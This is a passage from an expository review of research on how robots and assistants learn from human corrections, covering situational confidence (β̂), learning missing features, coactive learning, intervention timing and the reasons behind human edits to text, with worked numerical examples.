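Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues address this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by having the robot infer the rationality coefficient β, which they call its "situational confidence", along with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, since β would otherwise have no definite value. The inferred β is high if some set of weights makes the person look like a competent judge of paths, and low if the person looks erratic under every set. A low β suggests that the robot's features are the problem.

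Suppose a robot can model only preferences about height. It considers two hypotheses, that the person wants the cup lower or higher, and two values of β, 0.1 and 10. The four combinations start out equally likely. The person can push down, sideways or up. The rewards for these pushes are 1, 0.5 and 0 if the person wants the cup lower, and 0, 0.5 and 1 if they want it higher.

| Push | Belief that they want the cup lower | Belief that β is 10 |
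|---|---|---|
| Down | 81% | 60% |
| Sideways | 50% | 2% |

A reliable person who cared about height would almost never push sideways, so the robot concludes that β is low and learns nothing about height. With β fixed at 10, the robot would also have stayed at 50% after the sideways push, but with no sign that anything was wrong.

For full demonstrations, which a robot can analyse afterwards, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues carry out this calculation with 19 sets of weights, nine values of β and 1,500 sample paths. It takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so for corrections they estimate β first, from the effort in the push. The estimate, written β̂, comes from the following argument:

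1. The person first decides what feature values they want and then chooses a push that produces them.
2. Many pushes produce the same feature values and therefore earn the same reward. They differ only in effort, which costs λ times the squared size of the push.
3. Call the actual push u and the least effortful push with the same result u*. The wasted effort is ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖², where ‖u‖ is the size of the push.
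4. Under the Boltzmann model, waste makes a push less probable by a factor of exp(−β × λ × waste). A higher β also packs the person's likely pushes more tightly around u*, which multiplies the probability density there by β^(k/2). Here k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push.
5. The logarithm of the probability is therefore (k ÷ 2) × ln β − β × λ × waste, plus a constant. It is highest where its slope, k ÷ (2β) − λ × waste, equals zero.

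Solving for β gives:

β̂ = k ÷ (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose k = 3, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10, and the robot knows only about height. The least effortful way to lower the cup is to push straight down, so u* is the downward part of the push. If ‖u*‖² = 9.5, the person wasted 0.5 units of effort and β̂ = 3 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 3. If ‖u*‖² = 4, the person wasted 6 units and β̂ = 3 ÷ (2 × 6) = 0.25. In the second case, the person pushed more sideways than down, so they were probably not trying to change the cup's height.

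These numbers have no fixed meaning, partly because they depend on force. Pushing twice as hard in the same direction quadruples the waste, which reduces the first person's β̂ from 3 to 0.75. The robot therefore needs examples of what β̂ looks like when people are correcting something it knows about and when they aren't. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues collect pushes from people who have been asked to correct a particular feature, and fit a curve to the β̂ values in each case. From these curves the robot estimates c, the probability that a known feature explains the push, and scales its update accordingly:

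new weight = old weight + α × c × change in the feature

Suppose values of β̂ around 3 are nine times as common when a known feature explains the push, and values around 0.25 are four times as common when none does. If both possibilities start out equally likely, c is 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. With α = 0.5 and a change in lowness of 0.6, the weight rises by 0.27 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The full formula also adjusts c for how far the features moved. If c is 1, the update follows the all-features rule, and if c is 0, the robot ignores the push.

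### Tests with real pushes

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues first checked whether β̂ can distinguish the two cases. They had twelve people each correct a seven-joint arm by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of a cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β̂ as if the robot had known about different sets of features, so the same push could be explained by one set but not another.

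On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). But a single β̂ is weak evidence of whether the robot knew about the feature. Calculated from F, that difference explains only about 2% of the variation in β̂, although a few very large values could account for much of the rest. When the robot didn't know about the feature, β̂ was close to zero. When it did, β̂ varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

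In the user study, twelve people corrected the arm as it carried a cup to a table. The cup was too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the ideal path beforehand and tried every task with both a fixed and an estimated β, without knowing how either method worked. Regret here is the difference in features between the ideal path and the robot's.

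| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood them better or did more of what they wanted. This is to be expected, because when someone corrects the cup's tilt, estimating β only keeps the robot from changing the cup's height by mistake. The robot still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

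The study compared the method only with the all-features rule, so it doesn't show whether estimating β works better than updating one feature at a time. The two approaches should fail in different situations. For example, if a robot has no feature for tilt, a person who straightens the cup it is holding will usually change some other feature a little, and the one-feature rule will learn from whichever feature changed most.

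### What β̂ can't distinguish

A low β̂ can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is clumsy. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a faulty model of how people behave. A person who wants a lower cup but has to lean across a table may push mostly sideways and produce the same β̂ of 0.25 as someone who wants the cup further away from them. Repeated corrections could help to separate the two cases, because a shaky hand pushes in varying directions while a person with a consistent aim keeps pushing the same way. But β̂ measures only how much effort the person wasted, not its direction, and even a method that kept the direction could mistake a habitual sideways pull for a preference.

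People can also look clumsy because they understand a feature differently from its designer. In one part of the study, twelve people demonstrated how to keep a cup close to the table. The robot scored closeness by adding up the distance at every point along the path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural. The robot could not settle on one explanation from a single demonstration, but it identified the right feature after pooling all twelve.

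The estimate can also be wrong when people correct two things at once. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each feature because people often change more than one by accident. Suppose a robot's model includes both a cup's height and its distance from a laptop, and someone deliberately pushes the cup down and away from the laptop with equal force. The calculation for height treats the part of the push meant for the laptop as wasted effort, and vice versa. If each part has a squared size of 4, with k = 3 and λ = 1, β̂ is 3 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.375 for both features, so the robot may discount a push that the two features fully explain.

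Calculating one β̂ for all the features together would cause the opposite problem. If a person can push in three directions and the robot has three independent features, usually no other nearby push produces exactly the same feature values. The waste is then zero and β̂ is infinite, whatever the person meant. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues describe this difficulty more generally: the more a robot can represent, the more easily it finds some explanation for a single correction, including a wrong one.

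The same thing happens when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues found this when they asked twelve people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and a laptop, but none for distance from people. From one starting position, no set of weights explained the paths well, and β was appropriately low. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was the goal. If the laptop later moves, that robot may carry hot coffee close to the person.

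They did not test this with corrections, but pushes should have the same weakness. If the direct route away from the person is also the direct route away from the laptop, the push wastes no effort and β̂ is as high as it can be. Similarly, cutting jargon usually shortens an email, so an email assistant that tracks length but not jargon could mistake those edits for a preference for brevity.

Varied situations give the robot a better chance of noticing that its known preferences don't explain a correction, as they do with other features that change together. In the study with demonstrations, some participants kept the robot's path away from their bodies but ignored the laptop. Pooling everyone's paths reduced the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation, though that explanation still ranked slightly above the others.

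### The cost of ignoring people

Discounting pushes that look inefficient protects the robot from unintended learning. But Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) point out in *StROL* that a robot that learns only from efficient pushes may learn nothing from someone whose pushes are very noisy, even when it has every feature it needs.

Mehta and colleagues instead change the learning rule so that it works for a wider range of pushes. An update is useful if it moves the estimate closer to the truth. If the true weight is 1 and the robot's estimate is 0.4, any increase of less than 1.2 is an improvement. An increase of 1.3 would bring the estimate to 1.7, which is further from 1 than 0.4 is. Before the robot is used with anyone, they generate simulated people with known preferences and noisy pushes, and train a neural network to adjust the updates so that as many as possible are improvements. They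 limit each adjustment to the size of the original update so that the network can't override the person's correction.

Twelve people then taught a real arm three tasks with Mehta and colleagues' method, the one-feature rule, and the method of Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues. The first method had significantly lower regret and required less correction time than the other two. With those two, some participants gave up after a few corrections and left the robot performing badly.

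But the new method was trained with assumptions about which preferences were likely, which gave it an advantage because they covered two of the three tasks. In simulations with a robot arm where the assumptions were wrong, it was no better than the older methods. The robot also had all the relevant features in every test, so β̂ had no missing feature to detect. The study shows the drawback of suspecting a missing feature when people are merely noisy, but not how the methods compare when a feature really is missing.

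### Features that people neglect

A robot can also have the right feature but no useful information about it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop, although they would mind if coffee spilled on the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) represents this by giving each feature its own β, which describes how consistently the person attends to that feature. The paper uses demonstrations, but the same difficulty applies to corrections.

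With a separate β for each feature, behaviour reveals only the product of each feature's β and its weight, just as it does with a single β. A person who cares a lot about the laptop (weight 2) but hardly attends to it (β = 0.05) behaves exactly like one who attends to it fully (β = 1) but hardly cares about it (weight 0.1). Both products are 0.1, so no number of similar demonstrations can distinguish the two people.

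The robot can at least find out which features are involved. When people control a feature, it varies little from one demonstration to the next. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees and passes 5, 30, 12, 40 and 18 centimetres from the laptop. The person was evidently controlling the tilt, and either ignored the laptop or didn't mind it. Since degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, Merker and colleagues compare each feature's variance with its variance in simulated paths, some from robots that pursue that feature and some from robots that ignore it.

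The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. People gave more informative demonstrations with this guidance than without it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to adjust the robot's beliefs and to direct people's attention when they answer questions about their preferences. Both approaches work only if the neglected feature is already on the robot's list.

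### Teaching the robot a missing feature

When a feature is not on the list, someone has to add it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed that the robot ask for data about the missing feature instead of more demonstrations of the whole task. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the same researchers developed the method further and combined it with β̂. If β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a feature.

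The person does this with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, they place the arm directly above the laptop and move it steadily away, then repeat this in other directions, without having to put a number on any position. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker throughout each trace, so every pair of positions in a trace gives it a comparison. A trace of 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, contains 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 pairs, and ten such traces contain 4,650.

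A neural network learns to give each position a value that fits these comparisons. If it gives two positions values of 2 and 1, it assigns a 73% probability to the first being closer to the laptop, and training raises that probability if the first really is closer. Unless the person says otherwise, the robot also assumes that every trace starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it is weakest, so the network learns to give similar values to all the starting points and similar values to all the end points. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. If that push reduced closeness to the laptop by 0.4 and α is 0.5, the new weight becomes −0.2 and the robot starts to avoid laptops.

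Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features in this way. Four traces were enough for simple ones, such as distance from the table. A more complicated feature, which discouraged the arm from passing between two objects, was still only roughly right after ten traces. The network also learned poorly when it received both the positions and the orientations of the robot's parts, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers gave it only one or the other, so somebody had to know in advance whether the missing feature concerned the cup's position or its tilt.

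Twelve newcomers then taught three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse. Their features were less accurate than the experts' on average, but not significantly so (p = 0.096), and were far better than untrained features. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from a newcomer gave the robot a more accurate reward function than a neural network learned from demonstrations, even though an expert had given those demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole reward function from newcomers' features.

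All twelve newcomers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Outside a study, a person has to work out what was bothering them and find a movement that expresses it, which would be hard for something like comfort. The method also has the weaknesses of β̂. A clumsy push can trigger an unnecessary lesson, and a missing feature correlated with a known one may never trigger a lesson.

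In Zurek, Bobu and colleagues' *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a robot shares control with a person and helps them reach goals it recognises. When none of the goals it knows explains what the person is doing, its confidence is low, so it hands back control, watches the person complete the task unaided, and adds the new goal to its list. This method outperformed earlier forms of assistance when the person's goal was new to the robot, and still performed well when the robot already knew the goal.

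Some preferences are hard to teach by moving the arm because they depend on the objects involved. Ngui and colleagues tested a preference for avoiding a laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup. They provided traces with an open cup and others showing that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed. The original feature-learning method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cases. Two newer models, which represent the scene as a network of objects and their properties, made almost no errors with the closed cup.

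Robots can add features more quickly from language, using a different test in place of β̂. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover what the person said. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to calculate it, before broadening or removing any features.

Dividing the work into these steps made the method more reliable. Across seven kinds of mismatch in a simulated grid, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A language model that rewrote the whole list of features at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99, and did worst when it only had to add a feature. The method also kept performing well over a series of five corrections, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

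In a further study, twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated the method significantly better at understanding their intent than one that could only add features (p = 0.006) and one that started with a long list of features and removed the irrelevant ones (p = 0.031). However, the researchers set the preferences in advance and chose widely shared ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The language model relies on common sense to interpret a correction, and this fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. It also uses the correction only to decide which features matter, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect if the robot already has a laptop feature.

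## Reading a correction as an improvement, and its timing as evidence

Whatever features a learner has, it must also treat the corrected version either as the behaviour the person wants or only as an improvement on what it replaced.

In the tilted cup example, the push raised the path's score for closeness to the table by 0.5 and lowered its score for keeping the cup upright by 0.2. If the new path is what the person wants, they must like it at least as much as a path at the same height with no tilt, so their weight for an upright cup can't be above zero. If the new path is only an improvement on the old one, 0.5 × (closeness weight) − 0.2 × (upright weight) must be above zero, so the upright weight must be less than 2.5 times the closeness weight. The person's actual weights were 1 for closeness and 2 for an upright cup, which fit only the second conclusion.

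The second reading is safer, but it wastes information when someone has put the cup exactly where they want it.

### Learning from improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, worked out what a learner can achieve if corrections are only improvements. In coactive learning, the system offers a result, such as a translation, and the person returns a slightly better one. The system never sees a score for either. A correction is "α-informative" if:

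reward of corrected version − reward of original ≥ α × (reward of best version − reward of original) − slack

Here α is the share of the possible improvement that the person's corrections deliver, and is unrelated to the learning rate. The slack, which is never negative, allows for corrections that deliver less than that share.

Suppose the robot's best possible path is a level one at the new height, with a reward of 2.7. The planned path scores 2.2, so the possible improvement is 0.5. The tilted push reaches 2.3, a gain of 0.1, so it meets the definition with α = 0.2 and no slack. An edit can also make things worse. Suppose the draft email scores 1.0, the best version scores 2.0, and the edited version scores 0.8 because losing "signed" outweighs the other changes. With the same α, the edit needed to gain 0.2 but lost 0.2, so its slack is 0.4.

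Shivaswamy and Joachims' basic algorithm starts with every weight at zero and always offers the option that its current weights rate highest. After a correction, it applies the all-features rule with a learning rate of 1. The tilted push therefore still lowers the weight for an upright cup by 0.2. The guarantee concerns average regret, the reward that the learner's offers lose compared with the best ones, over T rounds:

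average regret ≤ (average slack ÷ α) + (2 × R × length of the true weights) ÷ (α × √T)

R is the greatest length that a list of feature values can have. The proof has four steps:

1. Multiply each learned weight by the matching true weight and add the results. Each correction raises this total by exactly the true reward it gained.
2. The learned weights grow slowly. The learner had already offered its favourite option, so a correction never pushes the weights further in the direction they point. After T corrections their length is at most 2R√T.
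3. The total in step 1 can't exceed the length of the learned weights times the length of the true weights. This limits how much all the corrections together can have gained.
4. Each correction gains at least a share α of what was available, less its slack, so a limit on the gains is also a limit on the regret.

With two features scored from 0 to 1 and true weights of 1 and 2, R is 1.41 and the length of the weights is 2.24. For α = 0.2, the bound works out as follows:

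| Rounds | No slack | Average slack of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16 | 3.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Small corrections slow the learner down, but it still approaches the best behaviour. Corrections that keep falling short leave a floor that more corrections don't remove, which in this example is 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. The bound covers the worst case and isn't useful at 100 rounds, since rewards in this example only run from 0 to 3. In a simulated film recommender, regret fell substantially within tens of rounds.

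Occasional slips matter less than the table suggests. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a version for expected regret, which requires corrections to gain enough only on average. If nine edits in ten gain 0.3 and the tenth loses 0.2, the average gain is 0.25, which exceeds the required 0.2, so the slips add no slack.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever fix a fault that people tolerate and don't correct. If someone leaves the cup at a height that is 0.3 short of the best, the slack is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and dividing by α gives back the full 0.3.

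Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether everyday behaviour provides improvements, using records of 16 undergraduates who each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list, then scored the old and new rankings using five people's relevance judgements. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and usually identical for the rest. The students were looking for answers rather than correcting a search engine, so deliberate edits may be improvements more often. However, an edit can also introduce errors that a click can't.

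### How good real interventions are

In robotics, the evidence against treating corrections as ideal behaviour is stronger. *Q-OIL* examines interventions, in which a person takes over the controls for a while. Its eight participants steered a simulated arm with a 3D mouse as it learned three tasks, and produced about 40,000 timesteps of human control. (Some later experiments in the paper use simulated people instead.)

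The researchers trained an expert controller for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained to the goal after any action. They scored each action by dividing that number by the steps remaining after the best action, so the best action scores 1 and worse ones score higher. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their interventions 3.16. Progress was slower than the expert's in 83.0% of the stretches of human control, and in 30.1% the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

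These figures may exaggerate the problem. Wasting ten steps gives a score of 3 when the goal is five steps away but only 1.1 when it is a hundred away, so interventions would score worse than demonstrations if they happened nearer the goal. People may also have followed a good strategy that differed from the controller's, such as grasping an object from the other side. A person who moves away from the goal to free a stuck gripper may still be doing better than the robot would have. But coactive learning depends on how the person's action compares with the robot's own, and the person's action was often no better. Even "better than what it replaced" is therefore doubtful for a single moment of an intervention.

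*Q-OIL*'s method treats interventions as suggestions. The robot gets a small bonus for actions like the person's, which makes it try them more often, but what it finally learns depends on a separate signal for completing the task. The method keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier actions, because otherwise the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that made the person step in. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, it raised success rates by 10 to 50% and cut human effort by almost 30%. The method works only if the robot can tell when it has succeeded. A robot can detect that a peg is in a hole, but it has no such signal for whether someone minds a tilted cup.

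### Corrections that finish or undo earlier ones

A person can deliberately make things worse with one correction when they plan to follow it with another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right spot squeezes the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will infer that the person doesn't mind a squeezed bag.

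The researchers score the whole sequence instead. For two corrections, the score is:

evidence = decay × reward after first correction + reward after second − effort

The decay, a number below 1, gives earlier results less weight. For each hypothesis about what the person wants, the robot calculates the evidence and subtracts the highest evidence any sequence could have achieved. The probability of the sequence under that hypothesis is proportional to exp(difference).

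Suppose the first push makes 0.5 of progress but squeezes the bag by 0.6, and the second brings progress to 1.0 and removes the squeeze. Someone who cares about the bag's shape loses 2 points of reward per unit of squeeze, so their reward is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 after the first push and 1.0 after the second. Someone who doesn't care gets 0.5 and then 1.0. With a decay of 0.5 and no effort penalty, the evidence is 0.5 × (−0.7) + 1.0 = 0.65 if the person cares and 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.25 if they don't. The person who cares could not have done better, but the person who doesn't could have pushed one arm the whole way at once, for evidence of 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.5.

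| How the robot interprets the pushes | Belief that the person cares about the bag's shape |
|---|---|
| Before any push | 50% |
| First push, compared with leaving the bag alone | 35% |
| Both pushes, each compared with leaving the bag alone | 42% |
| Both pushes as a sequence | 56% |

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, nine people corrected the real arms in five trials each, and the robot had to choose among three possible reward functions. The robot chose correctly 82% of the time when it used the sequence of corrections, 31% when it treated corrections as independent, and 53% when it used only the final path, compared with 33% for guessing. The final path did poorly because the bag was never both on the right route and in the right shape throughout. In a simpler simulated task with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence.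 The researchers told participants what to want and asked them to correct the robot as well as they could, so the robot may have more trouble inferring what people want when their aims are vaguer.

Text raises the same problem in a milder form, because an editor can usually finish every change before anyone sees the result. Someone who changes "Friday" to "Monday" and then to "Tuesday" wants Tuesday, and an assistant that learned from each change would learn a false preference for Monday. But the edit history can also contain useful evidence that the final text lacks. If the person deletes "signed", notices, and puts it back, the sentence ends up unchanged, yet the sequence is good evidence that the word matters.

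### What the moment of stepping in adds

Every correction also involves a decision to act at that moment and not earlier. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether a robot can learn from this timing. They used data from 120 people who each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put blocks into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm at any time, and made 3,585 corrections. Participants believed that the robot was learning and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it was following planned paths, some aimed at the wrong place.

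The researchers trained a neural network to predict when people would step in, using seven measures of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. It predicted interventions better than a version given only the usual Boltzmann measure of how efficient the path was. They then combined two estimates of the intended goal:

P(goal) is proportional to P(timing if that were the goal)^0.8 × P(position if that were the goal)^0.2

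"Position" here means where the person first grasped the arm and how they began to move it. Suppose the timing favours the red hole over the blue one by three to one, and the position favours blue by two to one. The combined odds are 3^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 = 2.1 to one for red, a probability of 68%.

Adding the timing improved the robot's estimate of the goal at the start of a correction, as long as the researchers left out corrections from the last tenth of the planned motion. With those included, the combined estimate was worse than the estimate from position alone. Timing also didn't improve the estimate once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the hole. Timing therefore helps the robot guess the goal sooner, which would help a robot designed to assist during the correction.

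Wang and Fitzgerald turned the timing of 876 corrections from the same dataset into comparisons. In some, they treated the corrected motion as better than the rest of the robot's plan, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Others covered the period before the person stepped in. For these, they assumed either that each moment was worse than the one before or that the motion improved to a peak and then got worse. They trained a neural network to score the robot's behaviour from each set of comparisons. They then tested how well the scores identified the goal (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the right answer) and how well the scores predicted the time left until the person intervened.

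| Comparisons used for training | Error in goal | Error in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path better than planned path, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path better, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment before stepping in worse than the last | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction itself was the best guide to the goal, and the run-up was the best guide to when the person would act. A model that combined the second and third rows did well on both tests, including with people it had not seen in training. However, it was not significantly better on either test than the stronger of the two. The tests were also fairly generous, because training used the true goals and every motion in the timing test ended in a correction, so the model never had to recognise when a person would leave the robot alone. Wang and Fitzgerald have not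 yet tested whether a robot that uses these scores behaves better.

### Modelling the decision to step in

If an intervention is evidence of a fault, its absence may be evidence that the robot is doing well. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) build two assumptions into the learner: that the robot's behaviour is good enough whenever the expert isn't in control, and that an intervention marks the robot's situation as bad. Both assumptions constrain the values that the robot can learn. This lets the robot learn a lot from little feedback, and a driving task needed only about a minute of expert control.

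Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the firm line between good and bad with a probability:

P(person steps in) = Φ(value of person's action − value they expect from robot's action − c)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) = 84%, and c is the effort of intervening. Suppose the person could move the cup to a path worth 2.7 and expects the robot's path to be worth 2.2. If c is 0.3, they step in with probability Φ(0.2) = 58%. If the robot's path is already as good as theirs, the probability is Φ(−0.3) = 38%. The learner starts with a 50% belief that the robot's path is as good as the person's, and the table shows that belief after the person does nothing.

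| Effort of intervening (c) | Steps in if the robot's path is worse | Steps in if it is as good | Belief that it is as good, after no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 38% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 7% | 53% |

The person's expectations matter as much as the robot's behaviour. If they wrongly expect the robot to lower the cup by itself, completing a path worth 2.6, the chance that they step in falls from 58% to 42%, though the robot hasn't changed. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method learns a model of what people expect but, as they acknowledge, assumes those expectations are accurate.

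In their study, ten people supervised a robot arm fitting a block through a matching hole and took control about 30 to 40% of the time. The method predicted interventions better than always guessing "no intervention" and better than an ordinary neural network. In a separate test with one real supervisor, the robot reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each. The method also beat or matched earlier methods in simulation, but the simulated people there used the method's formula to decide when to intervene.

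Knowing when to step in is a different skill from knowing what to do next. *RLIF* (2023) models the two separately, because a person may recognise a bad movement and still be unable to produce a good one. If the person is clumsy at the controls, a learner might reasonably give more weight to the timing of a correction than to its content.

### When silence means approval

Inferring that people approve of an action because they left it alone is least reliable when they wait before intervening. In *Q-OIL*, people tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, and a model based on recent progress predicted their interventions better than one based on the quality of the current action. Its predictions were still poor, since only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık similarly mention people who let a robot fail in a recoverable way before taking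 control.

Wang and Fitzgerald's 876 corrections are the ones, out of 3,585 in the full dataset, that began in the first 90% of the planned motion, so most corrections apparently came in the last tenth. A robot that treated every moment before a correction as approved would often have counted approval for a path that the person was about to reject. Some people may not have been able to see until the end that the block would miss.

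Reaction time causes a smaller error of the same kind. If a robot arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and a person takes half a second to respond, the arm covers 10 centimetres of unwanted path before they touch it. Discarding the last moments before an intervention would correct this if the delay is fairly constant. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) includes reaction delay in its experiments, but in its theory the chance of an intervention depends only on the current situation and action.

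People also intervene for reasons unrelated to their preferences. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), they tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a difficult stage of a task and hand back control once it has passed that stage. When they don't intervene during the easy stages, it may be only because the robot needed no help.

With text, the main problem is probably inattention. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability that a person likes the closing line of their emails and a 50% probability that they dislike it. Someone who reads the line and dislikes it changes it 90% of the time. If the learner assumes that people read everything, one untouched closing line raises the probability that the person likes it to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 91%. If the learner assumes that people read that far only 30% of the time, someone who dislikes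 the line leaves it alone with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%, and the probability that the person likes it rises only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.73) = 58%.

The assumption about whether people read to the end matters more over many emails. If a person decides afresh each time, ten untouched closing lines raise the learner's belief that the person is satisfied with them to 96%. But if 30% of people always read to the end and the rest never do, that belief stays at about 59% no matter how many emails there are, because the learner can't tell a satisfied reader from someone who never looks.

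Shivaswamy and Joachims' algorithm avoids this trap. When the person leaves a result unchanged, no feature changes, so the algorithm doesn't update its weights. That is a sensible default for an email assistant with no record of what the person read. An edit is some evidence that the person paid attention to the rest of the sentence, so the words they left alone there are more informative than an untouched closing line. But the person who changed "Friday" to "Tuesday" didn't notice that the same sentence had lost the word "signed".

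## What people change when they edit a model's text

In the email to Priya, the new deadline and the missing "signed" are changes to the same sentence, but an assistant should learn different things from them. Edits to text fall into roughly six kinds:

| Kind of change | In the email | What an assistant should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Factual repair: corrects a false statement or supplies a missing fact | "Friday" becomes "Tuesday" | The fact, while it remains true |
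| Task repair: makes the text do what the person asked for | None, but the draft might have thanked Priya for the contract instead of requesting it | How to interpret such requests |
| Stable style preference: brings the text closer to how the person usually writes | "Hi", if they greet everyone this way | The habit |
| One-off adaptation to context: suits this reader or occasion | "Hi", if last week's email offended Priya | Little or nothing |
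| Mechanical clean-up: fixes spelling, punctuation or layout | None, but the draft might have had a double space | The general rule |
| Newly introduced error: makes the text worse by accident | "signed" disappears | Nothing |

Edits to code fall into the same categories. A programmer may correct a wrong tax rate (factual repair), rename variables to match a team's convention (stable style preference), or change "<" to "<=" by mistake (newly introduced error).

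The same edit can be of different kinds depending on its context. Changing "Friday" to "Tuesday" is a task repair if the person had told the assistant that the deadline was Tuesday, but a factual repair if the assistant had to guess the day. Similarly, the word "Hi" can reflect a habit or an apology, and only other emails can show which.

Even a stable preference may hold only in some contexts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who writes informally to family and formally to colleagues.

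### Labelling the reasons for edits

Much of the research on why people edit concerns text that other people wrote. In *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia*, Yang, Halfaker and colleagues (2017) worked with Wikipedia editors to list 13 intentions, including copy editing, elaboration, simplification, updating facts, adding or checking sources, and vandalism. The wording of a change doesn't always show the editor's intention, since someone may delete a sentence to simplify an article or to vandalise it.

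Four students labelled 4,977 randomly chosen revisions, giving each revision as many intentions as it needed. Their agreement on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.782 overall. It ranged from 0.894 for vandalism to 0.394 for clarification. But alpha rises with the number of annotators. For four of them, the average correlation between any two is roughly:

correlation = alpha ÷ (4 − 3 × alpha)

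An alpha of 0.782 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.782 ÷ 1.654 = 0.47, and an alpha of 0.394 to only 0.14.

Yang and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score of 0.621. (F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The classifier also used the comments in which Wikipedia editors explain their changes, but few email assistants could count on having such comments. Without them, its score was 0.583. The difference may be modest because editors often leave the comment blank or mention only one of several changes.

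Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, built a dataset called IteraTeR from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, news stories and abstracts of scientific papers. Annotators gave each of 4,018 edits a single intention, and a classifier then learned to predict it:

| Intention | Share of edits | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 40% | 0.69 |
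| Fluency (fixing grammar) | 23% | 0.80 |
| Changed meaning | 22% | 0.53 |
| Coherence | 10% | 0.32 |
| Style (the writer's own preferences) | 3% | 0.13 |

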